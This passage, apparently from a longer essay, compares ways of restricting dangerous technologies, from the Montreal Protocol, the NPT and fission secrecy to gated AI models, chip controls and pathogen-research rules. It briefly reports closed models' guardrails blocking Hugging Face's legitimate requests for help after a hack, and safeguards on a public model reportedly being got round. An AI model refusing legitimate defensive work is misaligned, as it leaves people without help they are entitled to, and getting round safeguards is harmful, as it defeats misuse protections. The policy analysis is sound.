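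But the industry was already concentrated in 1975, when DuPont ran a well-financed campaign against regulation. By 1986 the company's interests had changed. American limits on aerosols had left producers with too much capacity and thin profits, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 made strict new American rules look inevitable. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. An international limit would create that market and bind DuPont's European rivals. When DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, its managers said the science was their only reason. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had already seen that its future business was in substitutes. The main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries.

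So a few holders could strike a bargain quickly once it was in their interest, and could have obstructed one before then. The many users of CFCs were less of an obstacle than one might expect. Circuit-board makers switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, sooner than DuPont had planned, which undercut the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

Newcomers were a bigger worry, because developing countries used few CFCs but were increasing their use fast enough to wreck the treaty if they stayed out. Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* restricts trade with countries that have not joined, which removed much of the reason to move a factory to one. In 1990 the industrialised countries also agreed to pay into a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes. No state has ever withdrawn from the protocol, according to *International Agreements to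 Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The large companies' technical lead was less durable. By 2015, China and India made half of the world's hydrofluorocarbons, one of the main groups of substitutes, according to C2ES (2015), an American environmental think tank.

The Protocol has also survived considerable cheating. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. The campaign group EIA (2025) was still advising governments on how to stop illegal trade. The ozone layer can recover despite the smuggling because each cylinder does so little damage. An oligopoly that leaked this much would be useless for controlling a pathogen, because one smuggled sample might be enough for a mass killing.

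### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, and requires every other member to renounce them and accept inspections. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other countries also had reason to sign because each was safer if its neighbours had no bomb.

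The excluded countries have mostly kept their side of the bargain. About 190 countries belong to the treaty, which they made permanent in 1995. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. Of the four other countries that have the bomb today, India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea signed and left. Only four more countries with the bomb after more than half a century is a good record for so powerful a weapon.

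The five have kept their promises less well. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but China is enlarging its arsenal, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. A separate treaty banning nuclear weapons won the votes of 122 countries in 2017, but no nuclear state has joined it.

Technology also leaked from the suppliers. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, where he had worked, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Exporting countries responded to the test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what its members may sell. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its main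 restriction. This gave India much of what other countries had been promised for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had refused to sign.

Despite these strains, writers on AI often take the nuclear arrangement as a model. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of international security agreements, found that their institutions often reserve seats for the most powerful countries, and suggests that an AI agreement could do the same for the leading AI nations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which participating states would regulate their own AI, share its benefits widely, and together withhold essential inputs from states that stayed out. The same paper notes that the main difference is that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is useful for almost everything. Countries would therefore find it much harder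 to do without AI than without warheads.

### Who may use Claude Mythos

In AI, the holders are companies. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not offer it to the public. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

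On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The American government soon forced the company to withdraw it for 19 days, but the company kept the two tiers. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), the public can now use Fable 5.2, while Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on hacking and biology, goes mainly to organisations that Anthropic has verified.

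Anthropic does what an oligopoly of firms would have to do: it lets customers use the model on computers it controls and never gives them a copy. Protection against misuse by the general public depends on safeguards, which Amazon's researchers reportedly got round in June. Protection against misuse by verified organisations depends on whom Anthropic trusts, and the anthrax letters suggest that vetted insiders can be dangerous too.

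The safeguards also hinder defenders. When attackers hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company asked closed models for help, but their guardrails blocked the requests, according to the Japanese article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* in @IT. It instead used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. This problem may be shrinking, since Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 per cent fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor.

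A restriction that cannot last may still be worth having, because if the holders of the technology discover a danger first, everyone else has until the lead runs out to prepare for it. In early December 2026, after recent advances in code-breaking, eight large technology companies and the US government urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI #197* that some of AI's new capabilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead.

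### A lead of a few months

Closed models have a short lead over open-weight ones. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a public closed model first matched its score on a common index to when the open-weight model became available. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, became available on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached its level. Several earlier open-weight flagship models were between two and six months behind at launch. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

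By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro also beat Fable 5, less than five months after Fable 5's release and about seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. A higher overall score does not show that a model is as good at hacking, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received them.

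Other estimates of the lag are similar or longer. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Public questions can end up in training data, so the secret tests are probably the better guide. Raschka notes that companies may have had equally good models privately before release, which would make the real lag longer.

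Someone who has a model's weights may also lack the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the weights of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that one recommended set-up uses 64 or more specialised chips. On one index, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points lower than the best open model overall. Most individuals would have to rent the strongest open models from a hosting company, which could in principle monitor them but would have less reason to do so than a developer with a reputation to protect.

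Moonshot tried a different safeguard, removing material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but its predecessor had scored 33 per cent. Moonshot therefore gave up only about a sixth of the improvement, presumably because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on such material. It is still encouraging that Moonshot, under no known obligation, accepted a worse score for the sake of safety.

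Stopping publication would be more effective, but many companies benefit from open models. According to @IT, the White House hinted in late July, within a week of Kimi K3's release, that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. By the end of the week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models, including Google and OpenAI, which had at first held back. Anthropic has consistently warned that open-weight models lack guardrails, though as a seller of closed models it would also gain from a restriction. Banning American companies from using the models would do little to stop an attacker, who could still download them.

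### From a billion dollars to a million

Even if nobody published any weights, the falling cost of training would eventually let new suppliers enter the market. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor r each year, it takes ln(C₁/C₂) / ln r years to fall from C₁ to C₂. If the cost falls threefold each year, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in ln 1,000 / ln 3, or about 6.3, years.

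Recent figures imply a faster fall. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports an estimate from Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, that the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 has fallen from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (small pieces of text) in three years, or about 3.7-fold a year. The price of use is only a rough guide to the cost of training. For training, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of a thousandfold fall over five years, or about fourfold a year.

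| Yearly fall in cost | $1 billion to $100 million | $1 billion to $1 million | $1 billion to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 3.7-fold | 1.8 years | 5.3 years | 8.8 years |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 5.0 years | 8.3 years |

The first column matters because a cult as rich as Aum Shinrikyo would have to wait only about two years. It would still need people able to train the model, and a thousandfold fall in the past does not guarantee another. Kembery thinks progress in making models smaller could hit unknown limits, but could also speed up if AI automates AI research.

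An attacker would be more likely to use a published model, which someone else has paid to train, than to train one. The table therefore shows how long an oligopoly could last if neither its members nor newcomers published a model. At present, an oligopoly lasts a few months.

### Treating chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the fullest plan for keeping dangerous AI among a few holders. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that might bring one of them dominance. Terrorists and small rogue states are less predictable, so the plan would limit what they can do.

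It has three layers, modelled on controls for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In one layer, compute security, governments would track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, officials would visit data centres to count the chips, and somebody would verify the disposal of old ones. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays, accurately enough to identify the country, and shut down if they were in the wrong one.

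Under information security, companies would protect their models' weights against terrorists and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues do not think companies could keep out a superpower's spies without severely hampering their own work. They also want countries to agree never to publish the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. The last layer, AI security, covers refusals, filters and identity checks. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to licensing, because the best safeguards change every year and most agencies could not keep up.

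The uranium comparison is the weakest part of the plan because it fails once training ends. A finished model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train, so chip controls can delay the training of a dangerous model but do little after someone has published one. Hendrycks and colleagues address this with their rule on virologist-level models, but the rule may have come too late. Open-weight models have already overtaken OpenAI's o3 on general tests, and o3 did better than most expert virologists at troubleshooting.

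Liability would also fail in the worst case. A company that expected to pay for ordinary harm would take more care, but it could not pay for a million deaths, and the threat of damages beyond what would bankrupt it would not make it any more careful. Mandatory tests before release, which Hendrycks and colleagues also propose, do not have this problem.

Their case for cooperation with China is stronger. The United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse because neither country gained from terrorists getting it, and the same should be true of AI that could help make a pathogen. But China would have to give up more at first, because its leading companies publish their weights. The United States also directs its chip controls mainly at China rather than at terrorists, which makes a joint scheme harder to agree on.

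*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes turning the chip controls that began in October 2022 into a treaty. Countries that joined a "Secure Chips Agreement" would track their chips and accept safeguards, and countries outside it would lose access to the best chips. The existing controls rely on a few chip-producing countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so their governments could enforce such a treaty. But their leverage may shrink. The newsletter aicentral reports in *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* that the Chinese developer Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model entirely on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company.

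The controls still have an effect. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, closing a route through overseas data centres. According to *The Business Times*, Moonshot expects that losing access to these data centres entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more. A longer lag would give defenders more time but not stop anyone from using the models that are already public.

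### Selling shares in the oligopoly

The nuclear bargain offered the excluded countries help with power stations. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes part ownership as a way to make a concentrated industry acceptable to those outside it. Under government rules, one or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. People and governments all over the world could buy shares, which would spread the profits, and some of the control, without spreading the technology.

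In his example, a single American company would issue several classes of share, with one, ten or 1,000 votes each. Anybody could buy the one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that had accepted rules for responsible AI could buy those with more votes. No country could own more than perhaps 20 per cent. Foreign shareholders might fear that Washington would seize the company once it became valuable, so some data centres could be abroad. Several countries could also hold digital keys, and the company's computers would keep running only while enough of those countries sent a signal.

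Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of humanity who live elsewhere. He estimates a Gini coefficient of 0.96 for such a project and about 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership, on a scale of inequality where 1 means that one person has everything. The difference is small, and he acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence.

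The voting rules could weaken it further. If founders held 1 per cent of the company in shares with 1,000 votes each, and everybody else's shares carried one vote each, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread, but founders have little reason to give up their votes. A few of them could also use the technology to take power.

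Shares also pay money, whereas rival governments mainly want security. Bostrom concedes that China would probably continue its own projects even if it owned shares and trusted American promises. He thinks the shares might make those projects less urgent, and that this is worth having because the alternatives would do less. The order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026 made the promises harder to trust, since an investor who can lose access to a product overnight may reasonably wonder whether it could lose its shares too.

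He does not choose between one company and several. Competition among several would keep prices down and prevent a monopoly, but a company that paused to improve its safeguards might fall behind a less careful one. A single company could pause without that risk, but nobody could turn to a competitor if it behaved badly. For a technology that could kill on a mass scale, the argument for very few companies is stronger, because the danger depends on the least careful one.

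### What competition law allows

Competition law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, or to whom. American law gives a company acting alone wide freedom to choose its customers, so Anthropic's restriction of Mythos raises little legal difficulty. But if five AI companies agreed to refuse the same customers, or to delay their next models, they would risk prosecution and private lawsuits.

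Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, despite the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that judges could not make an exception on the ground that competition itself seemed dangerous. The CFC producers' joint testing was easier to justify because they still competed over the substitutes themselves.

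Bostrom suggests that the government could waive enforcement of competition law. A waiver by federal prosecutors would not bind the states or private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses, and a new president could withdraw it. An exemption written into law would be safer. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defence against competition claims. The government used this provision for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

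Such an exemption should be narrow. It could let companies agree on which requests to refuse, what minimum safeguards to adopt and how to share warnings about dangerous customers, but not on prices. Officials would still have to check whether each refusal served safety, because a company can call almost any rival careless.

### How much of this exists

Nuclear weapons remain the main example, protected by scarce materials that an easily made weapon would not need.

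Three American AI companies released flagship models in November 2026 that customers can use only through the companies' own services or approved cloud providers. Anthropic reserves its least restricted version for verified users. No treaty prevents anyone from publishing the weights of equally capable models, and other developers have recently done so within about two to six months of such releases.

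There is no comparable group of holders for engineered pathogens. Thousands of laboratories have the general equipment and skills, although far fewer companies make DNA to order.

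## Coordination among researchers: agreeing not to pursue or publish

Licences, inspections and exclusive suppliers control a technology that already exists. Researchers could act earlier, by agreeing not to do certain experiments or not to publish the results. Such an agreement does not need police to enforce it, but a single capable group that refuses to join can make it fail. Physicists tried to reach one on nuclear fission in 1939 and failed, but largely succeeded when they tried again a year later.

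### Szilard's letter to Paris

Leo Szilard feared the consequences of his chain reaction from the start. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

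The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made the danger much more real. If a uranium nucleus released more than one neutron as it split, those neutrons could split other nuclei. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard explained that both men had wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

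On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on fission. As in Bostrom's easy-nukes story, explaining the danger would also spread it, but Szilard chose to explain. He mentioned a chain reaction and extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would cable if the Americans decided on any restrictions.

The letter probably revealed little to the French, who were already interested in chain reactions, but it did not persuade them. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he too was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

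By then the Americans were close to an agreement. Fermi still disliked secrecy but accepted a majority decision, and the Columbia physicists asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a scheme to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile share the manuscripts. Leading British physicists promised their support, as did a rival group in Washington.

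Joliot refused. The official American history of the bomb project, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributed his refusal to a letter already printed in an American journal. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his group could hardly imagine everyone keeping a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose the credit, as well as the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also read a news release that wrongly credited Americans with a discovery the French had just made.

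On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany responded by alerting their governments, and official research programmes followed.

### The committee that held papers back

In 1940 Szilard withheld a paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded several colleagues to withhold theirs. Columbia also held back Fermi's measurement showing that carbon would work well in a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

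In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organized American journals to withhold sensitive papers on fission. He chaired a small committee of the National Research Council and asked journal editors to send it every paper on fission before publication. The committee passed sensitive papers privately to a few researchers and promised to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks, and without government involvement, it controlled what American journals printed about fission, a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

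Several things had changed since Joliot's refusal. German troops were overrunning France, and physicists in Britain, France and Germany had already stopped publishing. The request now came from a committee of the scientific establishment. Breit also had to persuade only a handful of editors, who controlled the journals physicists needed to get credit. Authors would lose little by waiting because they were promised that their papers would keep their original date.

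But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British work on fission had vanished from the journals. He concluded from this that those countries must be building a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin. The physicists who stopped publishing had wanted to keep the weapon from Germany, and many of them went on to help build it. Their success is therefore good evidence that scientists can keep a secret from an enemy for a few years, but weaker evidence that they can stop a technology from appearing.

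### The least cautious laboratory decides

In 1939 one group in Paris decided the matter for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this tends to happen even when everyone means well. If any member of a group can act alone, the member with the most favourable view of the action decides for everyone. The larger the group, the more likely that someone's view is much too favourable.

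Suppose that 20 laboratories have each found the same dangerous result and that each independently has a 5 per cent chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Persuading some of them to leave the decision to others helps less than one might hope:

| Laboratories deciding for themselves | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 20 | 64% |
| 10 | 40% |
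| 5 | 23% |
| 1 | 5% |

If all 20 kept the right to decide, each would have to cut its own chance to about 0.26 per cent, about a twentieth of the original figure, to bring the combined chance down to 5 per cent.

The formula resembles the one for leaks in the easy-nukes story, but Bostrom and colleagues also explain where the 5 per cent might come from. V* is the true value of publishing, which is negative if publication would do more harm than good. Each laboratory estimates V* with a random error and publishes if its estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one laboratory wrongly publishes with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), and at least one of N does so with probability 1 − F(−V*)ᴺ. With normally distributed errors and a true value one standard deviation below zero, p is 16 per cent. The chance of at least one mistaken publication is then about 50 per cent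 with four laboratories and 97 per cent with 20.

The model assumes independent errors. Researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so their errors are probably correlated, which weakens the curse. Competition has the opposite effect, because a laboratory that expects a rival to publish gains little by waiting, as the French reasoned in 1939.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. One is for laboratories to share their data and arguments before anyone acts, though sharing may itself spread the hazard, which is Szilard's dilemma again. Another is for each laboratory to correct its own judgement. The winner of an auction is usually the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so a sensible bidder bids less. Similarly, a laboratory should ask how likely it is to be right if it is the only one in favour of publishing. In one version of the model, if there are two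 laboratories, each should act only if its estimate of the value of acting is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four laboratories, the threshold is one standard deviation.

The remaining remedy is to defer to the group. A draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) sums this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A researcher could follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote among those able to act, or, if they cannot communicate, guess how such a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias toward acting, because one person's errors are as likely to be too cautious as too bold.

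The draft acknowledges that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes the draft's admission that history does not clearly support the principle. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to everything, but a weaker reason not to apply it to a recipe for mass killing. Such a recipe could destroy a city, which Galileo's book could not, and nobody can withdraw it once it is public.

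The curse also works in reverse, when one member can spoil something that needs everyone's consent, such as a moratorium. Joliot's refusal to delay publication led the Columbia physicists to release their own papers, although most of the others had agreed to wait.

### Asilomar

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some of them worried that this might create a dangerous microbe by accident. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international meeting could discuss them. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, writes that, as far as anyone can know, researchers kept to the moratorium.

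About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that a few, such as some work with DNA from dangerous pathogens, should wait. The following year the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for everyone it funded, and much of the world's regulation took a similar approach.

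Dozens of laboratories could probably have broken the moratorium, because the technique was spreading fast. But they were asked to wait only about seven months, for a meeting at which they expected to get most of what they wanted. The rules came under more strain during the longer race to clone the insulin gene. In 1977 a San Francisco team in that race used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet approved. The team destroyed the results and started again with an approved carrier, and the public learned of the breach only months later.

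Critics have asked whether the scientists at Asilomar regulated themselves mainly to avoid stricter regulation by others. Sundaram notes that the meeting included only one bioethicist and that its agenda left out biological warfare. The omission of biological warfare matters most here because Asilomar dealt with accidents that no participant wanted. Its success is little evidence of how well self-regulation would work for discoveries that somebody might want to misuse.

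### The bird flu papers

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu was about misuse. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers showing that altered versions could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government but has no power over journals.

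In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, it supported full publication of one paper unanimously and of the other by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared that year. The Dutch government had meanwhile required Fouchier to apply for an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, and it granted the licence.

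Researchers also paused the work itself. In January 2012, 39 flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to stop such experiments for 60 days, and they later extended the pause to about a year. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), three leading flu researchers announced that some countries had met the conditions for restarting, and the signatories then declared the moratorium over. So scientists who wanted to do the experiments decided when the pause ended.

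From February 2013, the US government would fund such H5N1 work only if the proposal met seven conditions, including that the virus could arise naturally and that no safer method would answer the question. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at government laboratories, it stopped funding a wider group of experiments on flu and two coronaviruses. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) records that officials sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects that might have to stop. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a review procedure replaced it.

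The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, goes much further. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which includes making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if this could have serious consequences for society. An independent body reviews borderline projects. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the policy and thinks it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

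Other scientists fear that the ban will weaken preparation for future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules find the wording too vague. Their criticism is fair because the policy flatly prohibits the dangerous category, but a footnote adds that possible medical benefits should be weighed against the possible harm, which could change a project's category.

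The policy also relies heavily on researchers' own declarations. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no such concern, which should catch careless mistakes. A government can enforce restraint in this way without a new law, but only on those who seek its research funding. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the private sector does about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Companies without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures.

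### Deciding before the experiment

The flu dispute peaked after the experiments were finished and the papers written, which is a bad time to decide whether to publish. Lewis, Millett and colleagues point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that a public row over publication reveals to attackers which methods experts fear most, and can reward anyone who wants notoriety. They advise researchers to estimate the information hazard (the risk of harm from spreading true information) before starting the work, when they can still drop it quietly.

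But researchers have career incentives to publish. Funders increasingly want open data, and, as Lewis and colleagues note, universities seldom give tenure for unpublished work. In 2001 an Australian team trying to control mouse populations published its finding that a modified mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. This raised the worry that someone might modify smallpox the same way. The Australian government favored publication partly because other scientists might otherwise make the same mistake.

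Secrecy can also do harm. In 2013 researchers withheld the genetic sequence of what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could treat, which made it harder for other laboratories to work on a treatment. When some of those laboratories obtained the bacterium, they found that existing antitoxins did work. One commentator wrote that it would be unethical to hold back competitors for personal or commercial reasons. The main way researchers could abuse such an agreement is that a leading laboratory could cite safety to keep its data to itself.

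### Mirror bacteria

Scientists began campaigning against mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, before anyone could make them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such organisms could endanger life in general, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports. Several of them had hoped to create mirror life until their analysis changed their minds. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning and estimated that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away.

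The mirror-life scientists avoided much of Szilard's dilemma. He had to keep his warning private because a rival laboratory could use the information within weeks. They could explain the danger publicly while nobody was yet able to act on it. A public warning still carries some risk, since it can prompt someone to pursue the weapon. Lewis and colleagues write that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. With a decade's notice, the support gained by warning publicly is probably worth that risk.

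Agreement that mirror life should not be created is unusually broad. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the title's judgement, but adds that prevention is proving harder than one might think. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written by co-hosts of a September 2026 meeting in Singapore, describes the official positions. In March the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide precautionary moratorium. The US policy of July classes the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which bars federal funding for it. There is no binding global ban, and many of the restrictions do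 not cover private funding.

Scientists still disagree about which research to restrict. Mirror-image molecules last longer in the body, which makes them promising as drugs, and more than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one mirror-image amino acid. A ban on all mirror chemistry would stop this work, while a ban only on the finished organism would let laboratories develop every component, leaving a short last step for anyone who wanted to break the ban. The Singapore organisers suggest increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to an organism that can reproduce.

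They also warn that mirror life could be less than a decade away. In 2026 researchers in Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living components that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. This brings biologists closer to building cells from parts, though the cell is not mirror life. Dario Amodei has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI could shorten the time further.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

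Developers of biological AI models have tried similar restraint. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and some can design new sequences. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale removed proteins from viruses and from listed dangerous agents from the data used to train the public version of its protein model, ESM3. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms when it trained Evo 2, a large DNA model that it published in 2025 for anyone to download.

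The omission had the intended effect. Evo 2 did little better than chance at predicting how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses, although it did well on many other kinds of DNA. But anyone can train a published model further, and in late 2025 another group reported that doing so had restored part of the missing ability, though only part. On one test of predicting which mutations help a virus escape immunity, the retrained model scored about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

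Results for ordinary language models are more encouraging. In 2025 researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute trained models on text after filtering out material relevant to biological weapons. The filtering did not measurably reduce the models' other abilities, and the gap in their knowledge persisted after further training on about 300 million tokens of text meant to teach them the material. But the models could still use such information when someone supplied it, so filtering protects less if a model can search the internet. They were also much smaller than today's leading models, which may be better at working out what their training left out.

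A model trained without data on human viruses is of little help to honest users designing vaccines. Academic groups therefore train other models on viral data, and the least cautious developer again decides what is available. Epoch AI surveyed more than 350 biological AI models in early 2025 and found safeguards of any kind in only about 3 per cent. More than 100 protein designers signed voluntary commitments on responsible research in 2024, but nobody enforces them.

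Governments have so far left purely computational research alone. The American policy of July 2026 prohibits it only if it involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will instead monitor the use of AI in biology. Someone who used federal money to make a dangerous organism that a model had designed would still break the rules.

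### When restraint holds

Whether researchers can agree to hold back work depends most on how many laboratories could do it. In early 1939 only the groups in Paris and New York were doing the crucial neutron experiment, so one more signature on an agreement not to publish might have delayed the result for a while. A circular letter could not bind the thousands of laboratories that now work with microbes. Mirror life is still a good candidate for an agreement because it requires large investments and rare expertise, so only a few groups might manage to create it. An agreement will become harder to reach if AI lets smaller teams do the same work.

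The small number of fission researchers was not enough to keep results secret in 1939, because the reward for publishing first was too large. Joliot's group stood to lose credit and money by waiting. Szilard later suggested paying young physicists who held back their work, and Breit's system of dating withheld manuscripts protected their claims to discoveries. Biologists could do the same by depositing hazardous results with a trusted body that would certify the date. Researchers have less to gain from making mirror bacteria, because the useful products come from mirror molecules and the organism itself would bring little beyond fame.

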